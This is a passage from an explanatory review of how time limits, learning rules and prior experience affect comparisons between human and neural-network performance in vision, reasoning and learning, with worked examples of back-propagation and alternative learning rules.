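The cascaded networks came closest to people, with very low curve-fit errors and the only category-wise correlations above 0.5. One early-exit network, MSDNet, reached nearly all of its accuracy at the first exit, and another, SCAN, improved gradually but over too small a range. The recurrent network did worst overall. The steepness of the human curve stayed almost constant however noisy or blurred the images were, and no network fully reproduced this.

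Even the cascaded networks matched people's absolute accuracy only on clean images. On degraded images, the networks' best score fell as low as 20% of what people achieved without a time limit. People's best score with a time limit never fell below 40% of that level.

The cascaded networks also had an advantage in training. They were the only ones whose training procedure allowed larger errors in early answers than in late ones, which directly encourages accuracy to rise gradually. Subramanian and colleagues also tested a version that kept this procedure but ran its layers one after another instead of in a cascade. Its curve-fit error was also very low, so the training procedure may contribute more to the close fit than the cascade does.

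### Why recurrent networks did well on another test

The recurrent network's poor result is surprising because the same type of network had predicted human reaction times better than feedforward networks did in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020).

Their network can run for up to eight cycles. After each cycle, it gives a probability for every category, and it stops when the entropy of these probabilities falls below a threshold. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

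*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each category. With two categories, the entropy is 1 when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, about 0.47 when they are 90% and 10%, and 0 when the network is certain. A lower threshold therefore requires more certainty and usually more cycles. At any given threshold, easy images need fewer cycles than hard ones.

Spoerer and colleagues asked 20 people to judge, as quickly and accurately as possible, whether the objects in 96 pictures were animate. They then correlated people's reaction times with the number of cycles a recurrent network needed for the same pictures. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the feedforward networks early exits. The best recurrent network predicted human reaction times better than any feedforward network did, but less well than the other participants' reaction times did.

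Subramanian and colleagues fixed when people and networks had to answer and compared their accuracy, whereas Spoerer and colleagues let them stop when ready and compared how long each image took. Spoerer and colleagues' earlier experiment could hardly have compared accuracy, because the median accuracy was 100% on 91 of the 96 pictures. It also had two categories instead of 16, and Subramanian and colleagues point out that people can learn to tell animate from inanimate things without identifying the object.

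Training may also have played a part. Spoerer and colleagues rewarded correct answers equally at every cycle. They suggest that this trains the network to be accurate early, which would leave less room for accuracy to improve with time. Such a network could still take longer on the images that people find hard, and so score well when its reaction times are compared with theirs.

Reaction times include more than the time it takes to see an image. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares a network's computing time with human reaction times from a task in which people clicked one of ten labels around an image. Most responses took between one and two seconds, and searching for the label and moving the mouse plausibly took about a second of that. If this extra time is the same for every image, it doesn't affect the correlation, but it would badly distort any estimate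 of how many milliseconds a network cycle lasts.

### How RTNet reaches a decision

A more direct test of whether a network can match human timing but not human accuracy comes from Rafiei and colleagues. They built RTNet, which accumulates noisy passes, and tested it on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 alongside recurrent, early-exit and cascaded networks. RTNet works as follows:

1. Training gives every weight a range of likely values instead of a single value.
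2. For each pass, the program draws one value at random for every weight, which creates a slightly different network each time.
3. This network processes the image and produces eight scores, one per digit, that add up to 1.
4. The program adds the scores to eight running totals.
5. It draws new weights and repeats the process until one total reaches a threshold.

The digit with that total is the answer, and the number of passes is the response time. The program also calculates a confidence score, which is the winner's lead over the runner-up.

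Suppose the threshold is 3. A clear digit that scores about 0.9 on each pass reaches that total after four passes, while a blurred digit that scores about 0.4 needs eight. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts these numbers to two and three, but with so few passes, a couple of unlucky draws can produce the wrong answer. More passes let the random errors cancel out, so RTNet trades speed for accuracy without special training.

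Sixty people saw the same digits, covered in different amounts of noise, for 300 milliseconds each. They aimed for speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. Rafiei and colleagues adjusted the noise in each network's images until its overall accuracy matched the human level. They did this to remove absolute accuracy from the comparison and focus on which images people and networks got wrong and which took them longest.

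The researchers expressed each network's success as a share of the noise ceiling, the best fit any model could reach given how much people differ.

| Network | Accuracy on each image | Response time for each image |
|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 62.5% | 79.6% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 64.4% |
| Early exits (MSDNet) | 16.1% | 50% |
| Cascaded | 16.1% | 20.3% |

The recurrent network, which used Spoerer and colleagues' design, predicted fairly well how long people would take over an image but not whether they would get it right. This makes both earlier results more believable. But the 0% exaggerates the failure because it comes from pooling all four combinations of noise level and speed instruction. Within each combination, the network's accuracy did correlate with people's.

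The cascaded network, which had done best with the beeps, did worst here on response times. Its accuracy can rise with time at about the human rate even if it doesn't take longer on images that people find hard. The speed instruction was also much gentler than a beep. In RTNet, for example, it changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Like people, RTNet also sometimes gives a different answer when an image is repeated. People did so 36% of the time and RTNet 20% of the time. The other three networks always repeated their answers, because nothing in them varies from one run to the next. Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favored RTNet by design.

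Recurrent networks look better when researchers vary how long people see an image. Sörensen and colleagues had 36 people look for a target in a rapid stream of images, then gave a recurrent network the same streams and varied how many steps each image lasted. The network best predicted people's responses to the briefest images when it ran for a few steps per image, and to longer images when it ran for more steps. The type of time limit people face therefore affects which network seems most human.

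### Do hurried people make the same mistakes as networks?

If a brief view reduces human vision to a single pass, people given one should score about as well as feedforward networks and also fail on the same images.

Ollikka and colleagues tested the effect of viewing time with computer-made pictures of 51 objects, some upright and some turned to unusual angles. Subjects chose between two names for each object. With unlimited time, people took about two seconds and were right on 98.9% of the rotated objects. They scored 88.4% when they saw the picture for 150 milliseconds and 69.8% when they saw it for 40. Five feedforward vision networks averaged 67.1%, close to people's score at 40 milliseconds.

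People and the networks made different mistakes. The researchers measured error consistency, which is how often two subjects are both right or both wrong beyond what their accuracies alone predict. The networks agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people. For instance, all the networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right even after seeing it for only 40 milliseconds. People given little time had trouble with a jellyfish shaped like a lampshade, but the networks did not. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and the networks more on its details.

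The choice of images partly favored people. The researchers used another network, EfficientNet, to find the unusual angles, and it had misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. The five networks scored 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the rest, while people did about equally well on both. But even on the images EfficientNet had classified correctly, people with unlimited time were nearly perfect, while the best feedforward network scored 82%.

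These networks are now old, and even in 2024 people did not outperform every model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which processes both images and text, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, about the same as people with unlimited time. Claude 3 Opus, another such model, scored 45.8%, which is below chance.

In *Error consistency between humans and machines as a function of presentation duration*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2024) examined how long people must see an image before they make characteristically human mistakes. They showed clear, blurred and noisy images for between 8.3 and 266 milliseconds, each followed by a mask. After 16.6 milliseconds, or two screen frames, people could sort the images into eight categories far better than chance, and Klein et al. report that the consistency between different people's errors was already stable.

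The consistency of people's errors is already stable at short display times, which suggests that much of what those errors have in common arises very quickly. If it came from slow, deliberate thought, the errors should become more consistent as display time grows. This stability does not by itself show how closely people's errors match a network's, but together with the results on unusual angles, it is a reason to doubt that a time limit can make a person a fair stand-in for a feedforward network.

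### Counting words instead of seconds

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can measure their thinking time by counting the tokens in that chain, known as reasoning tokens. Seconds would be a poor measure because the same model runs faster on better hardware.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared reasoning tokens with human response times on seven kinds of reasoning problem. Within each kind, the model tended to use more tokens on problems that took people longer. The same pattern held between kinds. Simple arithmetic took people little time and models few tokens, while puzzles with colored grids took a lot of both.

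The result supports using tokens to rank problems by difficulty. It doesn't establish how many seconds of human thinking correspond to a token, or that people and models solve the problems in the same way. A multiplication with more digits takes a person longer and requires more text to write out, whatever method the model uses. A stricter test would compare problems whose written solutions are equally long but take people different amounts of time.

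Token counts are also hard to compare between models. A large model does more calculation per token than a small one, so 500 tokens can involve very different amounts of computation. Models may also do part of their reasoning without writing it down.

Token counts can understate a model's effort. If one model writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem and its successor writes 100, the successor may have found a shorter solution, or it may do more of the computation between tokens. The count alone doesn't show which. Comparing token counts across problems for one model is safer than comparing them across models. It is safer still to check that the model's accuracy falls when it has fewer tokens to work with.

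Limiting a model's reasoning tokens is the nearest equivalent of giving a person a deadline. A researcher can cut off the reasoning after 100, 500 or 2,000 tokens, require an answer each time and plot the accuracy. The shape of that curve can then be compared with the curve for people tested under several deadlines. If the researcher instead lets the model write as much as it needs and gives people ten seconds, the gap between the scores depends heavily on the choice of ten seconds.

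### Hours of work and paused games

The time budget can reverse the ranking of humans and AI on long tasks. In November 2024, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

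The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, which gave them a great advantage when time was short, but the experts made better use of additional hours. Either group would have looked far superior if only one set of scores had been reported, the agents at two hours and the experts at 32.

AI agents have improved greatly since 2024, so these results no longer show where the two curves cross. But any single time budget can still mislead, and scores for several are more informative. An agent can also run many more experiments in an hour than a person can, and several copies can work at once. That speed is an advantage to an employer with a deadline and belongs in the score, but the number of attempts may be a better budget than the number of hours when a study measures how well people and agents use each attempt.

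Video games create the opposite problem, because a slow model can lose before it finishes choosing a move. VideoGameBench, a benchmark from 2025, had models play popular games from the 1990s using only what appeared on the screen. The delay before each action proved to be a major handicap, so a version called VideoGameBench Lite pauses the game while the model computes its next move. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the main benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite version.

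Pausing a game lets researchers test whether a model understands it even if the model reacts slowly, but it also changes the task. A player dodging a moving enemy normally has to notice it, choose a response and press the button within a fraction of a second. In a paused game, the model can spend a minute on the same decision. A human score from normal play is therefore the wrong baseline for a paused game. People should be able to pause too, or the model should play at full speed.

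## How back-propagation differs from learning in the brain, and what that does to accuracy

Viewing time and thinking time affect a score during the test, whereas a learning rule mostly affects it beforehand, by setting the strengths of the connections that a person or network starts the test with. Seeing what the rules do helps us judge whether a different rule would lead to different scores, and a network with two connections is enough to show this.

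### One training step

The network is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 1 and the input connection has a weight of 0.5, so the hidden unit's activity is 0.5. The output connection has a weight of 2, so the output is 1. The correct answer, or target, is 2. The error is half the squared difference between the target and the output, ½(2 − 1)², or 0.5.

Back-propagation corrects each weight according to its effect on the output:

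- Output connection: this weight multiplies the hidden unit's activity of 0.5. The output is 1 too low, so the correction is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- Input connection: this weight multiplies the input of 1, and the output connection then doubles the result. The correction is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

The program multiplies both corrections by a learning rate, here 0.1, to keep the steps small. The output weight rises to 2.05 and the input weight to 0.7, so the new output is 0.7 × 2.05, or 1.435.

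A plain Hebbian rule strengthens each connection by the product of the activities at its two ends. That product is 0.5 for both connections, so with the same learning rate both weights grow by 0.05, and the output becomes 0.55 × 2.05, or 1.128. This is closer to the target only by luck, because the target plays no part in the calculation. If the target had been 0, the Hebbian rule would still have raised the output to 1.128, while back-propagation would have cut it to 0.585. With more repetitions, the Hebbian output passes 2 and keeps growing. A network trained this way can learn which inputs tend to occur together, but it can't learn to give a particular answer.

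### Why neurons probably can't do exactly this

The correction for the input connection includes a 2, which is the strength of the output connection, further along the chain. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes signals in one direction, so there is no obvious way for information about the output synapse's strength to reach the input synapse. The brain would need a separate return path with a strength of exactly 2, and when this training step changed the output connection to 2.05, the return path would have to change to 2.05 too. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

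Timing is another obstacle. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio, 2025) points out that standard training alternates between computing an answer and learning from it, and treats signals as if they traveled instantly and in step. Neurons take time to respond, and they keep working while they learn.

Several other rules avoid some of these requirements. Feedback alignment still uses the error but sends it back through a fixed, arbitrary weight. If that weight is 0.3, the correction for the input connection is 1 × 1 × 0.3, and that connection's weight rises only to 0.53. The output connection changes as before, so the new output is 0.53 × 2.05, or 1.087.

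An arbitrary feedback weight can work even when it has the wrong sign. Suppose it is −0.3. The first step then lowers the output to 0.96. But if training continues, the input weight drops below zero, then the output weight does too, and eventually the two negative weights multiply to 2. The feedback weight stays fixed while the output weight comes to share its sign, which is the "alignment" in the name. Other researchers try to make the return path match the forward one. The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a rule that uses random fluctuations in activity to detect mismatched connections, so that distant synapses can align without communicating directly.

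In predictive coding, the activity changes before the weights do. The network holds the output at the target of 2 and lets the hidden unit settle. The input connection pulls the hidden unit's activity toward 0.5, and the target pulls it toward 1, the value that would make the output correct. It settles at 0.9, where the two pulls balance. Each connection then changes in proportion to the mismatch at its receiving end, multiplied by the activity at its sending end:

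- Input connection: the mismatch is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 1, to 0.54.
- Output connection: the mismatch is 2 − (0.9 × 2) = 0.2, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9, to 2.018.

The new output is 1.090. Both changes use only quantities available at the connection itself. However, the target's effect on the hidden unit depends on the output weight, so the return path still needs roughly the right strength.

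Reward-gated rules need only a single signal that reaches the whole network, not a return path. Suppose that random variation raises the hidden unit's activity from 0.5 to 0.6. The output rises to 1.2, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.32, and the reward signal indicates a better result than usual. The input connection then strengthens, because more activity in the hidden unit coincided with a better result. In a network with a million units that all vary at once, most of any improvement comes from units other than the one being adjusted, so it takes a great many trials to identify which units helped.

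| Rule | Input weight | Output weight | New output | New output if the target were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Back-propagation | 0.7 | 2.05 | 1.435 | 0.585 |
| Plain Hebbian | 0.55 | 2.05 | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| Feedback alignment (0.3) | 0.53 | 2.05 | 1.087 | 0.917 |
| Predictive coding | 0.54 | 2.018 | 1.090 | 0.919 |

The direction of these steps matters more than their size, since a higher learning rate would lengthen any of them. Every rule here except the Hebbian one moves the output toward the target, whatever it is.

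### Error signals in the brain

Until recently there was little direct evidence that individual neurons receive their own error signals. A researcher who records a brain during learning usually can't tell which neurons should become more active and which less, so a teaching signal would be hard to recognize. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by assigning roles to the neurons. They connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away. Six mice learned to control the pattern.

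The researchers recorded each neuron's cell body and its distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other brain areas is thought to arrive. When the pattern was moving toward the rewarded angle, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than their cell bodies would predict, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. When the pattern moved away, this reversed. A reward signal broadcast to the whole area should have affected both groups alike. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that suppress the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning was disrupted.

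*Nature* published the study in February 2026. Mark Harnett, who led it, told MIT it was the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex. The study is good evidence that the brain can tailor feedback to single cells, which many neuroscientists had doubted, but it is weaker evidence for back-propagation. The signals tracked changes in the error, whereas classic back-propagation uses the error itself. They were also faint. A decoder using the dendritic signals from before a trial ended could tell successful trials from unsuccessful ones only 57% of the time, where chance was 50%. Suppressing the dendrites also removed information about reward, so the disrupted learning can't be attributed to the loss of the error-like signal alone. Francioni and colleagues leave open where the signals come from and whether they change synapses or only help control the neurons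 from moment to moment. The experiment also didn't follow an error backward through several layers, as back-propagation does.

Theorists disagree about what the brain does with such signals. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, model a cortex in which dedicated error neurons carry out back-propagation. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) proposes that dendrites compute errors locally, as the difference between excitation from higher areas and inhibition from nearby cells. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue instead that activity first settles into the pattern that learning should produce, and the weights then change to preserve it. Predictive coding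 works this way in the example above.

Changes in the visual cortex don't settle the matter either. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026), in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, compared three monkeys trained to recognize eight objects with three untrained ones. Median selectivity for the objects at recording sites in a high-level visual area was 63% higher in the trained monkeys. The researchers then used back-propagation to train 660 versions of existing image networks on the same task. Of these, 208 performed about as well as the monkeys, and 59 of the 208 also reproduced the size of the brain changes on all three of the study's measures. But the study tested only training methods that rely on back-propagation, so a local rule might have done equally well.

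At least some changes in vision seem to need no error signal. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (2021) used a rule, based on recordings from monkeys, in which a neuron's response changes according to which images follow one another closely in time. The study used the rule to predict how the same kind of viewing changes people's recognition of objects.

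Some learning in the brain may use errors, as back-propagation does, and some doesn't fit Hebb's idea either, so it is too simple to say that brains learn by Hebbian rules and networks by back-propagation. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that operates over longer timescales than "neurons that fire together, wire together" allows. Sikarwar and Zhang, who cite the learning rule as a reason for caution, are right that the mechanisms differ, but nobody yet knows by how much.

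### When the rule can explain a gap in accuracy

Suppose people score 90% on a memory task and a network trained with back-propagation scores 80%. The learning rule could explain the gap, but so could the network's architecture (how its units are arranged and connected) or the data it learned from. To isolate the rule, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. They can do this with networks but not with people, who can't relearn the world under a different rule. If a new rule brings the network's score closer to the human one, the original rule plausibly explains part of the gap.

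A comparison of learning rules has to keep the architecture fixed, because architecture can change behavior by itself. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* (Tugsbayar, 2026) compared otherwise identical networks with and without feedback from higher layers to lower ones, on tasks that combined sight and sound. The feedback changed how the networks behaved, and one network, with connections modeled on the human brain, developed a flexible bias toward vision similar to the one people have. If the researchers had also changed the learning rule, they couldn't have told which change was responsible.

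Bacvanski and colleagues come close to a controlled comparison of learning rules. They simulated a relative of feedback alignment in continuous time, so the units' activity and the weights changed at the same time, with no separate phases for answering and learning. They also used back-propagation to train ordinary networks with the same number of hidden units on the same examples in the same order. One task was to recognize handwritten digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and the other was to tell which of two concentric circles a point belonged to. The table gives accuracy on new examples, averaged over three runs.

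| Task | Hidden layers | Back-propagation | Continuous-time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 86.3% | 92.1% |
| Digits | 2 | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| Circles | 1 | 82.7% | 94.7% |
| Circles | 2 | 94.9% | 96.8% |
| Circles | 3 | 93.1% | 95.7% |

The more brain-like rule scored higher every time, but this probably doesn't mean it is better. Bacvanski and colleagues also report that a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, scored over 89% on the digits. A well-trained network with hidden units should at least match that, so the back-propagation networks were probably trained poorly. The networks also differed in more than their learning rule. For instance, the continuous-time weights slowly decayed, and the two kinds of network adjusted their step sizes differently.

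The continuous-time rule is also closer to back-propagation than its name suggests. In the original form of feedback alignment, the feedback weights are random and never change. Here they also changed during training, and over time such weights drift toward matching the forward weights, as back-propagation requires. The table suggests that a rule of this kind can learn small tasks well, but it doesn't show how many points a network gains or loses by giving up back-propagation.

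The simulations were more informative about timing. A connection learns something useful only while the input and the matching error signal are both present. If an image lasts 50 milliseconds, about half of the useful change remains when the error arrives 25 milliseconds late, and none remains when it arrives 50 milliseconds late. In the digit task, the 50-millisecond delay reduced accuracy to about 10%, the chance level for ten digits. The same rule can therefore produce a good score or a chance-level one, depending on a delay that ordinary training leaves out.

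The differences between learning rules are clearer on large tasks. The review *Local processors* (2026) reports that feedback alignment, target propagation (which sends back desired activities instead of errors) and local rules for spiking networks have yet to match back-propagation on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, or in large-scale language modeling. This suggests that replacing back-propagation with one of today's local rules would make a large network less accurate. Back-propagation may not give networks the same advantage over people, because the brain may use a better rule than any of these and may have an architecture that suits it.

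How much of a network is trained can matter as much as the learning rule. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks on tasks that involve weighing uncertain evidence, such as combining two noisy cues about where something is. In one version, they fixed the hidden units' input weights at random values and trained only the output connections. With the same computational resources, these networks did far worse than fully trained ones. On the cue task, their typical error was more than double that of an ideal observer. Training only the output layer would be easy for a brain because no error has to travel backward, but the random hidden units gave that layer poor inputs.

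### Learning curves

A final score also doesn't show how a learner reached it. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) measured the whole course of learning. Seventy people recruited online learned to tell apart pairs of unfamiliar computer-made objects. On each trial they saw one object for about 200 milliseconds, at a random size, position and angle, pressed one of two keys, and found out whether they were right. There were 64 pairs, with 100 trials for each.

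People could only guess on the first trial, but they were right 65% of the time on the second and 87% by the hundredth. They averaged 82% over all trials.

Lee and DiCarlo gave the same task to 2,408 models. Each took a layer from a network already trained on photographs, froze it, and added a single adjustable layer that chose between the two keys. Seven simple rules adjusted that layer, all of the form

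new weight = old weight + *β* × *x*

where *x* is the activity that the image produces in the frozen layer and *β* is a number calculated from the feedback on that trial. The rules differ only in how they calculate *β*.

The comparison was properly controlled because the researchers tested every rule with every frozen layer on the same images. In this task, the choice of rule accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in how closely the models' learning curves matched the human ones. The choice of frozen layer, which determines what the learner can already see, accounted for 99.8%.

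But the result covers only a narrow family of learning rules. All seven use a single feedback signal to adjust one layer, and the weight transport problem doesn't arise with only one layer. Lee and DiCarlo say the study doesn't address whether the brain uses back-propagation. The frozen layers were themselves trained with back-propagation. If human brains change as the trained monkeys' did, the assumption that vision stays fixed while people learn new objects is only approximately right.

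Every model was less accurate than people during the first five trials, but many equaled or beat them in the last six. The best model averaged 88% over the whole session, six percentage points above the human average, though five people did better, averaging 92%.

Low learning rates probably don't explain the models' poor start. *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, an earlier version of the study by Lee and DiCarlo, explains that each rule used the highest learning rate that would keep it stable. All seven rules had the same weakness, so switching between them wouldn't have helped. People may have started with a better representation of the objects or learned in a way that none of the rules captures. They had also practiced on four similar pairs beforehand.

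In the conference abstract *Contrasting learning dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) found another difference that final scores don't show. They taught people and networks three new classes of 3D object from the same still images. Training with feedback alternated six times with tests on new images. The networks had already learned from other images so that they wouldn't start from nothing. People improved on the training images and the new ones at about the same time. The networks quickly improved on the training images, but their accuracy on new ones lagged behind.

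Huber and colleagues found that the networks matched the human curve well on new images. The difference appeared only when they added the training scores. The study doesn't show that back-propagation caused the lag in generalization, because it matched the inputs but not the architecture and didn't try another learning rule on the same networks. Back-propagation could be the cause, since it can fit individual training images before it finds what they have in common, but a network with a different starting representation might generalize at once even with back-propagation.

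Orhan and Ma compared one kind of network with both a monkey and people. The task was to assign a stimulus to one of two arbitrary categories, with varying amounts of visual noise. Their network received the same trials as the monkey, in the same order, and adjusted its weights after each one. The researchers matched its noise to the monkey's and chose the learning rate that best fitted the monkey's learning curve. With that one adjustment, the network followed the curve closely and changed how it set the boundary between the categories in the same way the monkey did.

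Six people who did the same task consistently beat the networks, and the networks didn't reproduce their learning curves. Orhan and Ma offer three possible reasons. The researchers had explained the task to the people and shown them examples from each category, people may have known similar tasks, and the human brain may have a more powerful architecture. If back-propagation can imitate a monkey's learning, the learning rule probably doesn't explain the human advantage, because monkey synapses presumably change in much the same way as human ones. The instructions are the obvious candidate. But the evidence comes from a single monkey, and the learning rate was chosen to fit that monkey.

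### The order of training and forgetting

People and networks differ more visibly when they learn one task after another. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on addition facts involving the number one and then on facts involving two, and it quickly forgot the first set. This is now called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because back-propagation changes whichever weights reduce the current error at each step, without protecting those that an earlier task relied on. If the two kinds of problem alternate, training on each keeps correcting the errors introduced by the other, and the network can find weights that work for both.

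*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people have the same problem. Participants learned by trial and error which trees would grow well in each of two gardens. In one garden, growth depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Some participants had long blocks of trials in a single garden, while others switched between the gardens at random. Everyone then took a test that mixed the two gardens.

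People who had trained in blocks did better on the mixed test, even though it resembled the other group's training. The networks, by contrast, learned both tasks when the trials were mixed but largely forgot the earlier garden after blocked training. Comparing people and networks only after blocked training would make the networks look incapable of learning two rules, and comparing them only after mixed training would understate people's ability.

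The 2018 experiment did not show that back-propagation alone was to blame, because good prior knowledge of the images explains part of the difference. When Flesch and colleagues let a network learn to represent the tree images before giving it a task, it forgot less, even though it still learned by back-propagation. The people who benefited most from blocked training also seemed to be those who had thought of the trees in terms of leaves and branches from the start.

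Flesch, Nagy and colleagues later changed the learning rule itself. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating and exponentially decaying task signals* (2023), they added a Hebbian step to ordinary training. This step strengthened the links between the signal for the current garden and the hidden units that were useful there, so each task came to use its own units and blocked training no longer erased the earlier task. They also let some of the previous garden's signal carry over into the next trial. This hurt the network when the gardens kept switching, as switching seems to hurt people.

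With both changes, the network behaved much more like the participants. The researchers kept the basic network and the task the same and compared versions with and without the additions, so this is some of the better evidence that a learning rule can affect a human–model comparison. But the sluggish signal changes the network's input rather than its learning rule, and the harm from mixed training depended on that signal. The Hebbian step was also added to back-propagation rather than replacing it, so the result isn't evidence for purely local learning.

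### Learning without changing any weights

All these comparisons assume that a network learns by changing its weights. Large language models can also learn from a prompt while their weights stay the same, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt lists three words in an invented language with their plurals, *tolu* and *toluka*, *sen* and *senka*, *bari* and *barika*, and then asks for the plural of *mod*. A capable model picks up the rule from the examples and answers *modka*. If it is asked the same question later without the examples, it can no longer answer.

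Back-propagation produces this ability indirectly. During training, a model predicts text better if it can use patterns from earlier in the same document, so training favors weights that detect and continue such patterns. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model learns from the prompt through its activity. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a layer of a simplified transformer can use its activity to carry out the kind of error-reducing step that training normally applies to weights. Small trained transformers behaved very similarly to this layer on simple prediction problems. It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models.

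So a language model acquires its weights through back-propagation, but learns from the examples in its prompt in a different way. People also have both a fast and a slow way of learning. Someone can play a card game as soon as they hear the rules, by keeping them in mind and drawing on years of earlier knowledge, while a tennis serve improves slowly over thousands of attempts. The people in Orhan and Ma's experiment had been told about the task, so they were probably relying partly on fast learning, whereas the networks had only the slow kind.

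The order effects directly test this idea. In *Human curriculum effects emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) started from the finding that people learn better from blocked examples when a task follows a simple rule, but from mixed examples when it doesn't. They put examples of a rule-based task in the prompts of language models and of smaller transformers trained to learn from context. The models did better when the examples came in blocks, as people do. When the smaller networks had to learn by changing their weights, mixed examples worked better.

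These networks were all trained with back-propagation, yet they showed either the human preference for blocks or the opposite one, depending on whether they learned in context or through weight changes. The catastrophic forgetting in the garden experiment therefore comes from learning through weight changes, and we shouldn't expect it in every network trained with back-propagation. In-context learning has its own limits, since the examples take up space in the context and leave no lasting trace once they are gone, whereas people can remember some of what they learned the next day.

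A researcher comparing how fast people and a language model learn from ten examples can either put the examples in the model's prompt or use them to update its weights. Putting them in the prompt is a reasonable counterpart to a person reading the examples and answering straight away. Updating the weights tests a slower process, so a low score would be poor evidence that the model can't learn quickly.

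## What people and models have seen and heard before the test

An adult who reads ten examples in an experiment has already spent decades looking, listening, reading and handling things, while a network has taken in only its training data. The input diet is everything a person or model has taken in before the test, and Sikarwar and Zhang list it among their five reasons for caution.

Imagine two identical copies of a network, with the same design, learning rule and starting weights. They are equally good at learning, so if they get different scores after training on different material, the material must be responsible. Diets can differ in four ways:

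- Amount: a copy that reads a thousand times as much text meets rare words far more often, so it will probably do better on a vocabulary test.
- Kind: a copy trained on still images has never seen anything move, which puts it at a disadvantage on a test about motion. Text leaves out tone of voice, and neither text nor video includes touch or the experience of acting. A person who judges whether a glass will tip over can draw on years of knocking things over.
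- Order: a copy that learns two tasks in separate blocks may forget the earlier one, as in the garden experiment.
- Selection: photographers tend to center an object and keep it upright. A copy trained on their pictures may do badly when objects lie on their side, which could be one reason why the networks in the study by Ollikka and colleagues struggled with unusual angles.

A pattern in what a person or model has seen before can raise the score on one test and lower it on another. If most training photographs of cows include grass, a network can identify cows partly by the grass. This makes it more accurate on similar photographs but less accurate on a picture of a cow on a beach.

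### Photographs and a child's view

Many image-recognition networks learn from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, which people have sorted into 1,000 classes. The training program shuffles the photographs, so a picture of a shark may follow one of a kettle. It supplies the correct label with each photograph and goes through the whole collection many times. But a child sees the same kettle for minutes at a time, from changing angles and partly hidden by someone's arm, and seldom hears its name while looking at it.

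Photograph collections offer much more variety, with hundreds of different kettles, but a child also sees what no shuffled collection shows, such as how one kettle's outline changes as it turns and which parts move together. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on recordings from a camera that one child wore on the head between the ages of 6 and 31 months. Models that learned from the recordings as video recognized objects more accurately and more robustly than models that learned from the same recordings as still images. Part of the human advantage over networks trained on photographs may therefore come from having seen things move.

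### Growing up with poor eyesight

Newborn babies see little fine detail, faint contrast or color. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, asked whether this poor start affects what a visual system learns. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and wrote a program that degrades training photographs to suit a network's simulated age. It changes three things:

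- Sharpness: the program blurs the image, with less blur as the network gets "older."
- Contrast: it splits the image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark and deletes those that are too weak for that age.
- Color: it mixes the photograph with a gray copy. If color sensitivity at some age is 25% of the adult level, the result is one quarter color image and three quarters gray.

Each pass through the photographs represents one, two or four months of life, depending on the version. The fewer months each pass represents, the larger the share of training that uses poor images. All versions are tested on sharp images.

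The main test used pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as an airplane covered in elephant skin. People nearly always answer "airplane," while ordinary networks tend to go by the texture. The researchers measured

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

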